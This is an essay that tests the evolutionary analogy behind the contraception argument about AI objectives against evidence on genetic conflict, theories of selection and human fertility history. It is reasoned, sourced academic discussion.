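Conflict between relatives can arise under ordinary inheritance. Robert Trivers showed this in 1974 with his theory of parent-offspring conflict, which *Troubled sleep* (Haig 2014) applies to human infants. Suppose that extra care raises the present child's fitness by B and reduces the fitness of the mother's other children by C. A gene in the mother is equally likely to be in any of her children, so it benefits from the extra care if B is greater than C. A gene in the present child benefits if B is greater than rC, where r is that child's relatedness to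 the others. When B is between rC and C, selection on genes in the child favours more care than selection on genes in the mother does.

Weaning is a good example, because breastfeeding suppresses ovulation and so delays the next birth. Suppose delaying weaning raises the present child's reproductive success by 1 unit and lowers that of a later half-sibling with a different father by 3 units. The later child has an even chance of inheriting each of the present child's maternal alleles from their shared mother, but no chance of inheriting the paternal ones from her.

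| Alleles | Weighted gain to present child | Weighted loss to half-sibling | Favoured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the mother | 1 | 3 | Weaning |
| In the child, from its mother | 1 | 1.5 | Weaning |
| In the child, from its father | 1 | 0 | Delay |
| In the child, same effect whichever parent they came from | 1 | 0.75 | Delay |

The last row uses the average relatedness of 1/4. This average applies to most genes, whose effects are the same whichever parent they came from, and it is also the value used to calculate the child's overall inclusive fitness. Delay raises that fitness by 0.25, despite being a loss for the alleles the child got from its mother. If the two children had the same father, all the child's alleles would have a relatedness of 1/2 to the later child, and weaning would be better for all of them.

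Maternal and paternal alleles can affect a child differently only if their activity depends on which parent they came from. This happens in genomic imprinting, in which chemical marks from the parent make one copy of a gene more active than the other. Suppose that the paternal copy of a gene does best if the child's cells make 10 units of a growth protein, and the maternal copy does best with 6. If each copy makes 4 units, the total of 8 is too low for the paternal copy and too high for the maternal one. Selection then raises the paternal copy's output and lowers the maternal copy's until the paternal copy makes all 10 units and the maternal copy makes none. Biologists call this the "loudest voice prevails" principle. Gardner and Ubeda point out that the average of the two optima would be best for the individual, so imprinting harms the organism when production settles at one copy's optimum.

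Most traits depend on many genes, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, modelled a child that shares its mother's resources with a later half-sibling. Gene copies inherited from the mother do best if the first child takes two thirds of the resources, and those from the father if it takes everything. By the model's formula, genes with no imprinting would do best at 80 per cent. Either side can increase its influence on the child's development, but doing so puts the child's health at greater risk.

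If the later child cannot use resources that a damaged first child leaves behind, the contest ends with the first child taking 80 per cent. Genes with no imprinting favour the same share, but the contest still damages the child. If the later child can use all of those resources, the maternal copies lose less when the first child is damaged, and the first child's share falls to 75 per cent. Conflict between genes can therefore harm an organism whether or not it changes the trait in dispute.

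### Night waking and its critics

Haig suggests that human babies wake at night partly because of this conflict. He revives a 1987 proposal by Nicholas Blurton Jones and E. da Costa that waking to suckle is an adaptation that prolongs the mother's infertility. The benefit to the infant could be large. In rural Senegal, 16 per cent of children died in their second year if a sibling was born in that year, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. Yet short intervals between births can be better for the mother's fitness. A study of the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, found that short intervals raised child mortality but gave mothers more surviving children, because the extra births outnumbered the extra deaths.

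Haig's genetic evidence comes from two rare disorders that involve the same cluster of imprinted genes on chromosome 15. Infants with Prader-Willi syndrome, who lack the paternal copies, suckle weakly and sleep a lot, while infants with Angelman syndrome, who lack the maternal copies, wake often. We would expect this pattern if paternal copies promote waking and maternal copies promote sleep.

The anthropologist James McKenna, who studies sleeping mothers and infants, thinks this explanation is too simple. *Night waking among breastfeeding mothers and infants* (McKenna 2014) reports that 40 per cent of infants' arousals in his research came about two seconds after the mother's. He suggests that frequent arousal may protect infants from dangerous pauses in breathing. He also doubts that severe disorders can reveal what genes do in healthy children, and he attributes part of the trouble with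 infant sleep to Western expectations. But he concedes Haig's theoretical point and withdraws an earlier statement that selection maximises infants' chances of survival and therefore their parents' reproductive success.

Hinde (2014), in *Essential tensions in infant rearing*, suggests that babies who wake at night may simply be hungry. Their sleep becomes more broken at around six months, shortly before they need more food than breast milk can supply. She also notes that the sleep of Wied's marmosets is most disturbed in the weeks when mothers ovulate and conceive again, which suggests that night nursing need not prevent conception.

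Haig replied that selection could favour waking both for food and for its contraceptive effect. He added that the marmoset pattern also fits his theory, because waking should peak just before the mother becomes fertile again. His defence is reasonable, but it means the marmoset evidence supports neither side. A more direct test, *The Mother–Offspring Conflict* (2021), found no support for the idea that infants lengthen birth intervals by tiring their mothers. Mothers with disturbed sleep but no postpartum depression had shorter intervals. This is evidence against exhaustion as the mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether suckling itself delays ovulation for long enough to matter.

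Researchers have not settled whether night waking is an adaptation for delaying births. Trivers's theory does not depend on the answer, since it requires only that caring for one child sometimes leaves another worse off, as the Aché data suggest. Evidence from other species is mixed, though parents and offspring can have opposed interests without disagreeing about every kind of care. In *Selfish Pups*, Paul and Bhadra (2017) observed free-ranging dogs and identified a period of conflict over suckling when pups were 7 to 13 weeks old. In earwigs, however, *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment* found only weak evidence of conflict after hatching.

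The weaning example also complicates the contraception argument. In his reply, Haig cites contraception as an obvious way for people to fool their genes. But if the mother used it to delay the half-sibling's birth, her own alleles would lose and her child's paternal alleles would gain.

### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in the 1970s that conflict inside a genome rarely has much effect on the organism. A selfish genetic element benefits a few genes and harms the rest, so a mutation anywhere in the rest of the genome can spread if it suppresses the element. Leigh called the genome a "parliament of genes" in which a "cabal" of a few selfish genes usually loses to the "commonwealth" of the majority, which has more opportunities to produce a suppressor.

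Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested the argument with mathematical models and simulations. Their main model concerns a "trait distorter", an allele that increases its own transmission by moving some trait away from the organism's optimum. Carriers with one copy pass it to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of their offspring, where t measures the bias. The distortion reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c_trait. When rare, the distorter spreads if

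c_trait < t(1 − c_trait).

If t is 0.5 and the distorter reduces its carrier's fitness by 0.2, it reaches 75 per cent of the carrier's offspring and spreads, since 0.2 is less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An unlinked gene that blocks the distorter can spread if it reduces the organism's fitness less than the distorter does. A suppressor that reduces fitness by 0.05 therefore spreads, so the distorter loses its advantage and selection eliminates it. The same suppressor would not spread against a weaker distorter that reduces fitness by only 0.03, but that distorter would also do little harm.

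A weak distorter may become stronger, because while it is unsuppressed, selection often favours versions with a larger effect, which reach more offspring. Once the distorter does more harm than suppressing it would, suppressors start to spread. Scott and West think suppression usually does little harm, so they expect most distorters to be either weak or short-lived.

New distorters keep appearing, however, and suppressors take time to evolve. Scott and West therefore also estimated the average distortion over long periods. If a fraction θ of the genome benefits from distorting a trait in a given direction, the average is approximately

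kθρ_D / [(1 − θ)ρ_S],

where k is the strength of a distorter, and ρ_D and ρ_S are the rates at which distorters and suppressors arise at each site in the genome. In women, the genes that would benefit from producing more daughters, those on the X chromosomes and in the mitochondria, make up about 4 per cent of the genome. With equal rates of mutation, the average distortion would be about 4 per cent of k. For the Y chromosome in one species of fruit fly, θ is about 0.001, and the average would be about 0.1 per cent of k.

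There is good evidence of this kind of suppression in fruit flies. In *Drosophila simulans*, an X-linked gene called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so that more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters. Presgraves and colleagues explain that biologists rarely see this effect because another gene, *Nmy*, which originated as a copy of *Dox*, produces small RNAs that silence it. Crosses between fly species can separate distorters from their suppressors, and skewed sex ratios then reappear. Scott and West infer from such crosses that natural populations usually keep distorters under control.

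### How far suppression restores one goal

The t haplotype is a difficult case for the parliament. Scott and West exclude such drivers from their model because they gain by disabling rival sperm, without having to move any of the organism's traits away from the optimum. Harming the carrier also harms the driver, so selection throughout the genome should reduce that harm. Yet embryos with two copies of t die. Presgraves and colleagues report no established suppressor of t, despite its age and extensive searches, and they do not know why suppressors evolve against some drivers and not others. *Ancient gene drives* describes the long survival of such drivers as a paradox, since theory predicts that most will either take over a population or disappear. Scott and West claim only that the most common outcome is a lack of distortion.

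Imprinting fits the theory better. In one of Scott and West's models, an imprinted gene for helping relatives also ends up either having a small effect or being suppressed. In the weaning example, most of the child's genes are not imprinted and therefore benefit from delay, so selection would favour suppressors of any maternal copies that caused early weaning. The child's inclusive fitness, which also favours delay, is then a good guide to what benefits its genes as a whole.

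Most of the mother's genes benefit from weaning. Suppressing selfish genes within each body cannot resolve the conflict between mother and child, because their interests can differ even when neither body has internal conflict. Haig makes a similar point about pregnancy, which often goes wrong even though both mother and fetus need it to succeed. He argues that selection pushes the genes within one body towards common goals but can push genes in different bodies towards conflicting ones.

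Suppression therefore restores something close to one goal per organism, with exceptions such as the t haplotype. This is enough for biologists studying why an animal behaves as it does, but it doesn't give a species one goal. Yudkowsky claimed a single goal only within a species, but even a mother and her own infant can have opposed interests.

A defender of the claim could reply that "maximise your own inclusive fitness" is the same goal for mother and child. This is fair if premise 1 is about the kind of quantity selection favours in each individual. It doesn't help if premise 1 means that evolution aimed at one result for humans in general, because a later weaning date can raise the child's inclusive fitness and lower its mother's.

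## Whether selection targets fitness or particular traits

Dark moths leave more offspring than light ones on sooty trees. We can describe this as selection for dark colour, for camouflage or for fitness. The fifth condition for a single objective was that we can use the evolutionary record to tell fitness apart from whatever went along with it. If we can't, calling fitness the objective and the other things proxies is choosing one description among several.

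### Hearts and the noise they make

Elliott Sober distinguished in 1984 between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it, which applies to cases like this. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection of a trait if animals that have it are fitter on average than animals that lack it, and selection for a trait if having it causes animals to survive and reproduce better. Suppose that some animals in a population have hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise, and the rest have neither the pump nor the noise. If the animals with hearts leave more offspring, pumping and thumping both become more common. Sober would say that there was selection of both traits, but selection for pumping only.

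Sober's illustration is a child's toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. The toy also has discs inside, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom, so the green balls end up at the bottom when a child shakes it. The toy selects green balls and small balls, since they are the same balls, but it selects for size and not for colour.

Experiments can separate perfectly correlated traits. Sober (2010) explains in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that biologists could muffle a heart's sound without stopping its pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the sound, and see which change reduces survival. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both.

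Sober was replying to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who had argued in a 2010 book that a mindless process cannot favour one of two perfectly correlated traits over the other. They also objected that the toy has no definite target. Someone who sieves flour wants the small pieces and someone who pans for gold wants the large ones, so whether a sieve selects for smallness or largeness depends on its user. Sober agrees about the toy but thinks that natural selection is unambiguous, because it favours traits that improve survival and reproduction, never traits that reduce them. This settles the direction of selection, but not which measure of reproduction counts or whether fitness is itself something that selection can be for.

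Fitness is an unusual property because it combines the effects of all an organism's other traits on its reproduction. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, asks whether selection depends on this combined effect or on the separate traits, and uses an example of Sober's in which the traits' effects cancel out. Suppose type A has a 90 per cent chance of escaping predators and a 60 per cent chance of escaping disease, while type B has the reverse. Both types survive with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so if they are otherwise alike they are equally fit. Yet disease kills more of type A and predators kill more of type B. If selection is a difference in fitness, there is no selection here. Jeler and Sober find this implausible and say there is selection for both kinds of resistance.

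Jeler adds a real example. In a 2004 laboratory study, the biologist U. Candolin examined the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an insect whose males have a claw-like segment on their front legs. When males competed to disrupt one another's matings, a large body helped and a large claw hurt by a similar amount. Large males also tended to have large claws, so claw size made no net difference to mating success. When females chose their mates, they preferred large claws. Selection can therefore act both for and against the same trait, even if its bearers end up neither fitter nor less fit than others.

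These cases are good evidence that particular traits are the causes of selection. Fitness is still needed, because resistance to disease counts as a target of selection only if it helps animals survive and reproduce. Jeler also relies on fitness to predict which types will spread. Lewens (2010), in *The natures of selection*, is more sceptical. He argues that Sober sometimes equates selection with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties, which are different things. He also sees no principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to fitness, and concludes that any account of what selection is will be partly arbitrary.

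### Breeding light moths

Sotala reaches a similar view of fitness through an example of artificial selection, where we know what the breeder wants. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Their colour depends mainly on one gene with two alleles, B1 (light) and B2 (dark). He starts with 100 moths and breeds those that look light enough to him, each of which contributes 100 eggs or sperm.

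| Genotype | Moths | Share that breeds | Breeding moths | B1 copies passed on | B2 copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 (light) | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 (in between) | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 (dark) | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The original moths carried 120 copies of B1, two in each light moth and one in each in-between moth, and 80 copies of B2. The fitness of B1 is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and the fitness of B2 is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The share of B1 rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. Mean fitness across all copies of the gene is 8,000/200 = 40. If the moths mate at random and the breeder applies the same rule again, mean fitness rises to about 41.9 in the next generation because more of the moths are light enough to breed.

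Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that this breeder is optimising for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the fitness values only show how strongly he favours the allele for lightness.

The breeder might instead prefer dark moths, and breed all of the dark ones, 75 per cent of the in-between ones and 50 per cent of the light ones. B2 then has a fitness of 42.5 and B1 has 30. Mean fitness rises again, from 35 to about 37 in the next generation. The population is getting darker instead of lighter, but someone who knew only that mean fitness had risen could not tell which colour the breeder preferred.

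The philosopher Steven Kimbrough made the general point four decades earlier in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* (1980). He compared four kinds of definition of fitness, from a count of actual offspring to inclusive fitness, and argued that each measures the intensity of selection. In the standard notation he sets out, three genotypes have relative fitnesses of 1, 1 − hs and 1 − s, where s is the strength of selection against the least fit genotype and h determines how much of that disadvantage the middle genotype shares. For the breeder who likes light moths, s and h are both 0.5. The equations would be the same if the breeder were selecting for long antennae.

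Kimbrough concluded that biologists can state the theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. They can say that some genes reproduce more than others for reasons other than chance, and that populations change as a result. This removes the word "fitness" but keeps reproduction, the part of the idea that the contraception argument depends on.

Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the more visible moths. Since the equations stay the same, he concludes that natural selection also optimises for particular traits. The traits it favours change with the surroundings, as when English moths became darker during industrialisation and lighter again after the air improved. Selection itself can also change which traits are favoured, as in frequency-dependent selection. In his view, evolution selected humans for many things at different times, such as caring about their children and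 being jealous of rivals, and people still pursue those things.

### Why dark moths spread in soot

The reader who conceded to Sotala that "IGF is the objective" is sloppy shorthand does not accept that the breeder example carries over to the birds. The same equations describe both cases, but the causal order is reversed. A breeder could pick a colour at random and then choose which moths reproduce to make that colour win. In a wood, the environment affects which moths survive and reproduce, and the winning colour depends on the result.

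A breeder who selects light moths will keep choosing them even if someone paints his shed black. But if soot blackens the trees in a wood, natural selection switches from favouring light moths to favouring dark ones. Both before and after the change, the moths that spread are those that survive and reproduce better. This suggests that survival and reproduction are closer to what natural selection optimises than any rule about colour is.

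This is a good answer to Sotala's claim that evolution selects for traits that are "in an important sense chosen at random". Dark moths spread because the soot helped them survive. Sotala partly concedes this when he says, more abstractly, that selection optimised the moths for a colour that suits their environment, since a colour suits the environment only if it helps a moth survive and reproduce there.

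The reader also compares evolution with the training of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training may fail once they learn to defend against it. The favoured tactic then changes, but the objective is still to win. Sotala objects that selection can favour bacteria that make a toxin and later favour those that don't, which he likens to rewarding AlphaGo for winning and then for losing. But making the toxin corresponds to a tactic, and multiplying to winning. Sotala anticipates this reply and answers that AlphaGo's rewards consistently shape it towards one goal, whereas evolution gave humans a mixture of motives. That answer is about what ended up in human minds, the subject of premise 2, and doesn't show that selection lacked an objective.

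A debate about frogs raises a more serious difficulty. A leopard frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, most of which are flies. Philosophers who explain mental content by natural selection want to know whether the frog's brain represents a dark moving thing, a fly or food. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes a popular way to choose. If the dark moving things had been pellets instead of flies, frogs would not have evolved to catch them, so the target must be flies. But the same reasoning also makes food the target, because frogs would not have evolved to catch flies if flies had not been food.

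Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths pointed out that the argument can be taken further. If food had not improved fitness, frogs would not have evolved to catch food, so the target must be "a fitness-enhancing thing". The same reasoning gives this answer for every mental representation that selection has produced in any animal, which they considered absurd. Artiga thinks both the popular argument and this criticism misuse Sober's distinction.

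The test with the soot has the same structure. If we keep asking what would have happened had a trait not helped its bearers reproduce, reproduction always comes out as the target, because selection favours a trait only if it does help. This is true of moths, frogs and humans, but we know it from the definition of selection, without studying the history of any species. Sober similarly accepts that selection for an even sex ratio in one population and selection for altruism in another have little of substance in common.

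Selection for dark colour, for camouflage and for survival are compatible descriptions of the same process in the moths, at different levels of detail. The general description explains why the favoured colour changed, but predicting what the moths will look like requires the specific one. Sotala is right that naming fitness as the objective does little to predict which traits an animal will have, and his critic is right that selection favoured those traits because of their effect on reproduction.

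### One strategy for every environment

Another reader of Sotala's essay tries to describe fitness as specifically as a trait. Selection favours long fur in animals that live somewhere cold, and short fur if they move somewhere warm. Throughout, it also favours "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur", and some animals do change their coats this way. In principle, we could expand fitness into an enormous strategy that lists the best response to every possible environment. Selection would always favour that strategy, because it already allows for every change.

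The difficulty is that an animal has to carry the machinery for each response. Suppose the ability to switch coats reduces an animal's offspring by 1 per cent in every generation, while a permanently long coat reduces them by 20 per cent in a warm generation and not at all in a cold one. If one generation in ten is warm, switchers keep 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of their potential growth over the ten generations, and animals with permanent coats keep 80 per cent, so switchers do better. If one generation in fifty is warm, switchers keep only 61 per cent over the fifty generations, while animals with permanent coats still keep 80 per cent. Switchers do better only if a warm generation comes at least once every 22 generations, approximately. After 500 cold generations in a row, switchers that began as half the population would make up less than 1 per cent of it.

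Mutation adds to the problem by damaging instructions that no animal is using. A brain that works out the best response instead of storing it would avoid the long list. But the same reader points out that a dragonfly's brain is too small to represent the idea of fitness, and that a bigger one would need space and energy that a dragonfly cannot spare. For most of our history, even a human who tried to calculate fitness would probably have done worse than one with simple desires, because there were so many ways to get the calculation wrong.

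One can infer that evolution could not have selected for fitness instead of particular traits, because selecting for fitness just means favouring whichever available traits do best. This removes much of the contrast in Sotala's title, but it also limits what premise 1 can mean. The complete strategy would include an instruction to seek children more directly if sex stops leading to pregnancy. Past selection could build in that instruction only if ancestors faced this situation often enough for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. If they did not, we can infer from "evolution optimised humans for fitness" which response would leave the most descendants, but not that selection ever pushed human minds towards it.

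### DNA or the pattern it carries

Reproduction usually passes on DNA together with the information in it and the traits that information produces. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this leaves the supposed objective undefined. He was commenting on Nate Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), in which Soares asked readers whether they really care that their children have genomes, and whether they would protest if the children moved to silicon. Turner replied that the history of selection fits the objective of spreading copies of one's genome just as well as it fits the objective of spreading the patterns that make one up, in whatever medium. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that the data cannot show which hypothesis is correct.

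Sober's test for hearts does not help here. Selection can favour one variant over another only if a population contains both, as Kimbrough notes in discussing the geneticist Sewall Wright. No human population has ever contained people who stored their heritable information in anything but DNA, so there has never been selection among humans for using DNA rather than another medium, or for indifference between the two.

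Many biologists think that early organisms stored their genetic information in RNA and that DNA later took over that role. If so, our ancestors changed the medium that carried their genes, and nobody describes that change as a failure to reproduce.

The ambiguity matters for the treatment that replaces a child's DNA in Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a few holdouts at first and then almost universal acceptance. But they do not specify what the treated children would pass on to children of their own, and three versions are possible:

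| What the new machinery does | Parents' DNA in later generations | Parents' heritable traits in later generations | Later generations exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the parents' genetic information and passes it on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passes on a standard design instead | No | No, except where the design matches | Yes |
| Keeps the child healthy but prevents reproduction | No | No | No |

In the first version, parents who accept the treatment do badly if the objective is DNA itself, but perfectly well if it is the pattern that DNA carries. Their choice therefore shows a divergence only if we assume that the molecule matters. The second version is a better test because the parents' own variants disappear on either reading, even though the family continues. The third is better still because the family line ends too. But it is much harder to predict whether nearly all parents would accept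 treatment in the second and third versions, so the prediction is most plausible in the first version, which is the weakest test.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, argues that the reading based on molecules is wrong. It distinguishes the molecular gene, a particular kind of DNA sequence, from the Mendelian gene, a unit of heredity, and holds that selection acts on the second. If success meant having more DNA molecules, animals could easily achieve it by storing extra copies of the genome in every cell. They generally don't, and some cells, such as human red blood cells, discard their DNA. On this view, passing on one's traits *is* propagating one's genes. The essay therefore calls it confusing that Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits but deny that they care about genes.

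The essay is right that selection does not favor alleles merely for increasing the total amount of DNA. An allele that doubled the DNA in its carrier's muscles without affecting the number of children would double the count of molecules but be no more common in the next generation. A defender of the molecular reading can respond by counting only the DNA that reaches new organisms. But that count and a count of heritable traits give almost the same results for all of human history, so Turner's problem remains.

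A footnote in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* acknowledges that there are exceptions. Transposable elements are selfish genetic elements that insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. If this happens in the cells that produce eggs or sperm, the offspring can inherit the extra copies. For these elements, making more of the molecule is a way to succeed. They are a poor model for a goal that a whole person might have adopted, because their success doesn't help the rest of the genome.

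The essay also claims that most humans are at least roughly aligned with the objective, because they want the future to contain many people who resemble them. This does not follow if the objective is inclusive fitness, which does not count strangers' children. Other people's descendants can satisfy a wish for humanity to flourish just as well as one's own can. Even on the reading that does not require DNA, only a preference for passing on one's own family's traits would be a preference for inclusive fitness.

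Soares largely accepts the ambiguity. He agrees in his essay that it makes no sense to ask whether evolution "wanted" descendants or copies of the genome, but he denies that this improves the outlook for AI.

Turner's broader reading cannot cover everything that people pass on. A childless teacher may shape the ideas of thousands of pupils, but genetic selection favours the traits that make someone such a teacher only if the teacher's relatives have more children as a result. Our ancestors could influence other people without having children, and vice versa. The evolutionary record therefore lets us separate heritable traits from ideas, but not from the DNA that carried those traits.

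## What human birth control and fertility show

The second premise of the contraception argument is that humans stopped serving inclusive fitness once technology allowed them to, and the standard evidence is birth control. But people limited their families long before the pill, often by harsher means. Researchers can also use family records to check whether people who have few children end up with fewer descendants.

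### Limiting families before the pill

Breastfeeding is a common way of limiting births, even when no one intends it to be. A mother who breastfeeds a child for two or three years is unlikely to conceive for much of that time. According to a 2025 review, *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where predators are common, which postpones the next pregnancy. In parts of West Africa, custom required couples to abstain from sex until the mother had weaned her youngest child. Late marriage also limited births in Europe. In two parishes in the Swiss canton of Glarus, couples married only after saving enough to set up a household, and women's median age at first birth was 25, according to *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023).

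Abortion and infanticide were deliberate. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala quotes several cases from anthropologist David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Aché of Paraguay disposed of about one child in five. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births, or 38 per cent, ended in infanticide.

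The Ayoreo figure comes from interviews in one small society, and the count is affected by what women remembered and were willing to discuss. Ayoreo women commonly had several brief affairs before settling into a lasting relationship, and often buried the babies from those affairs at birth, so the rate for children of settled couples may have been lower. By the time of the interviews, the women were growing bananas and living in mud houses, which makes their behaviour an uncertain guide to that of ancestral foragers.

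Killing a newborn can leave a mother with more surviving children. Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018) retells a case that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded among the Yanomami of the Amazon. A woman named Bahimi tearfully explained that she had to kill her newborn son because keeping him would have meant weaning an older child too early. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that maximising reproductive success is different from maximising births. Suppose a woman who gives birth every two years has 10 children, of whom 40 per cent survive, while one who gives birth every three years has 7, of whom 65 per cent survive. On average, the first raises 4 children and the second 4.55.

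Some societies without modern contraception had high birth rates. Gurven (2012) reports that Tsimane women in Bolivia averaged about nine births each, and that 13 per cent of their infants died. Infant deaths were more common when births were close together, consistent with the assumption in the arithmetic above.

Sotala infers from the history of infanticide that the link between sex and children was already unreliable before contraception. People have always weighed children against other things, and foragers, for whom children are a burden, have wanted fewer than farmers, who can put them to work. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to forager habits. On this view, people with small families weigh the burdens and benefits of children in the same evolved way as their ancestors did.

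This is a fair correction to the history, but forager birth rates do not match modern ones well. The demographer Nancy Howell estimated that !Kung women had about 4.7 births each, which is low for a society without modern contraception but twice today's world average. Foragers cannot have raised fewer than two children per woman for long. They cannot have raised many more than two either, since a thousand people growing by 1 per cent a year would number over a billion after 1,400 years. Foragers therefore needed several births to raise about two adults. In a rich country with 1.5 births per woman, almost every child survives, but the next generation is still smaller than the last.

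### Sex, children and care

The contraception example is most persuasive if sexual desire was evolution's only means of producing children. Sotala objects that sexual desire alone could never have been enough, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. He distinguishes three desires: for sex, for having children, and for caring for children, including other people's. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without producing a child, but it does not satisfy the other two.

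People's behaviour supports the distinction. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 78 per cent of respondents had children or wanted them, despite the availability of contraception. Dynomight points out in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that we can imagine a species that invented birth control and then stopped having babies. Humans instead freeze their eggs and undergo difficult fertility treatment. Some adopt unrelated children, which can satisfy the desire to care for a child without increasing inclusive fitness.

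A person can want children, however, without wanting many. The reader who replied to Sotala accepts that several desires lead people to have children, but argues that those desires now produce fewer children than they did in the ancestral environment. A plausible reason is that there was little selection for wanting any particular number. As long as sex led to pregnancy and parents cared for their babies, people had large families even if they didn't set out to. Now that people can choose how many children to have, many feel that two are enough.

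The example therefore needs restating. Most people who use contraception want both sex and children, but they also want other things that compete with having a third or fourth child.

### When fertility fell

The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate. Our World in Data (2026) defines it as the average number of births women would have if they lived through their reproductive years at the birth rates of a given period. The rate falls temporarily when many women postpone births, even if they eventually have the same number, so a very low rate in one year can make families look smaller than they will end up being.

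The world fertility rate was above five births per woman in the 1960s, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than two thirds of people now live in countries below replacement level, the rate at which each generation is just large enough to replace the last, according to the Economics Observatory article.

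The global fertility rate may already be too low to sustain the population. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. The UN projects a rate of 2.23 children per woman for 2026. After adjusting for recent birth registrations, the two economists estimate that the rate is no higher than 2.19, while the global replacement level is about 2.20. They acknowledge that this gap is within measurement error. The fall is no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico.

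In much of Europe, fertility began to fall well before the pill went on sale in 1960. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, describes two stages. In the first, families typically shrank from more than five children to fewer than three. This stage lasted from the late nineteenth century to about 1970 in most European countries. In the second, women postponed their first birth from before age 25 to around 30, and fertility often fell below two children per woman. For most of the first stage, couples relied heavily on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion.

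This timing is a problem for a simple version of the argument, in which people pursued sex and a new technology happened to remove the children, because European couples were already limiting their families when doing so meant less sex or less enjoyable sex. But the timing also makes premise 2 harder to dismiss, because it shows that people wanted fewer children and were not just having fewer as a side effect of a new invention.

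### Vining's problem

If people used their resources to raise as many descendants as possible, we would expect those with more resources to have more children. They often do in small-scale societies. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* cites many studies in which wealthier people, particularly men, have more children, although other studies find no association or a negative one.

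In 1986 Daniel Vining argued that this pattern had broken down in industrial societies, and called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behaviour as a product of evolution. According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), he observed that high-status families did not use their greater resources to have more children, either while fertility was falling or afterwards. His challenge started decades of evolutionary research on low fertility.

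Later evidence on this pattern is mixed. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022) finds that among Chilean women past childbearing age, those of higher social position had fewer children. But *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers who took the same military tests, and finds that men in the lowest category of cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children than men of average ability, while men in the highest category had 0.14 more. Cognitive ability is not the same as wealth, but these results make it hard to claim that success in modern societies always goes with fewer children.

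Vining's problem is reduced but still serious. Even where successful men have slightly more children than others, the difference is tiny compared with the number they could afford to raise. Status may once have led reliably to more descendants, but many people now pursue it even though it brings them few or no extra children.

### Could fewer children mean more descendants?

Having fewer children might still increase fitness if those children did so well that they eventually left more descendants. Several theorists have built models in which this happens. Testing the idea requires records that follow families for generations.

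Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used such records from Sweden. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants until the end of 2009. They also knew the size and social position of the families these people grew up in. The study covers four generations, from the parents of the Uppsala babies to the babies' grandchildren. Some great-grandchildren had been born by 2009, but many had not.

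To compare families whose generations overlapped, Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness. They predicted how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and existing children, and multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. For example, a grandchild predicted to have 1.6 more children added 1.6 × 1/4 = 0.4 to the estimate.

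Small families did help the children get ahead. Children from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than those from families with seven or more. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The advantage was largest in families that were already well off. It lasted into later generations but faded. Original family size explained 2 per cent of the variation in education among the Uppsala babies and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

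The Uppsala babies grew up to have 1.7 children each on average. Those who had more children also had higher estimated fitness, so small families did not produce more descendants. The relationship was close to a straight line across the whole range of family sizes. If an intermediate number had been best, the line would have bent downwards at the high end. People with at least six siblings also had higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two children, by 0.12 standard deviations.

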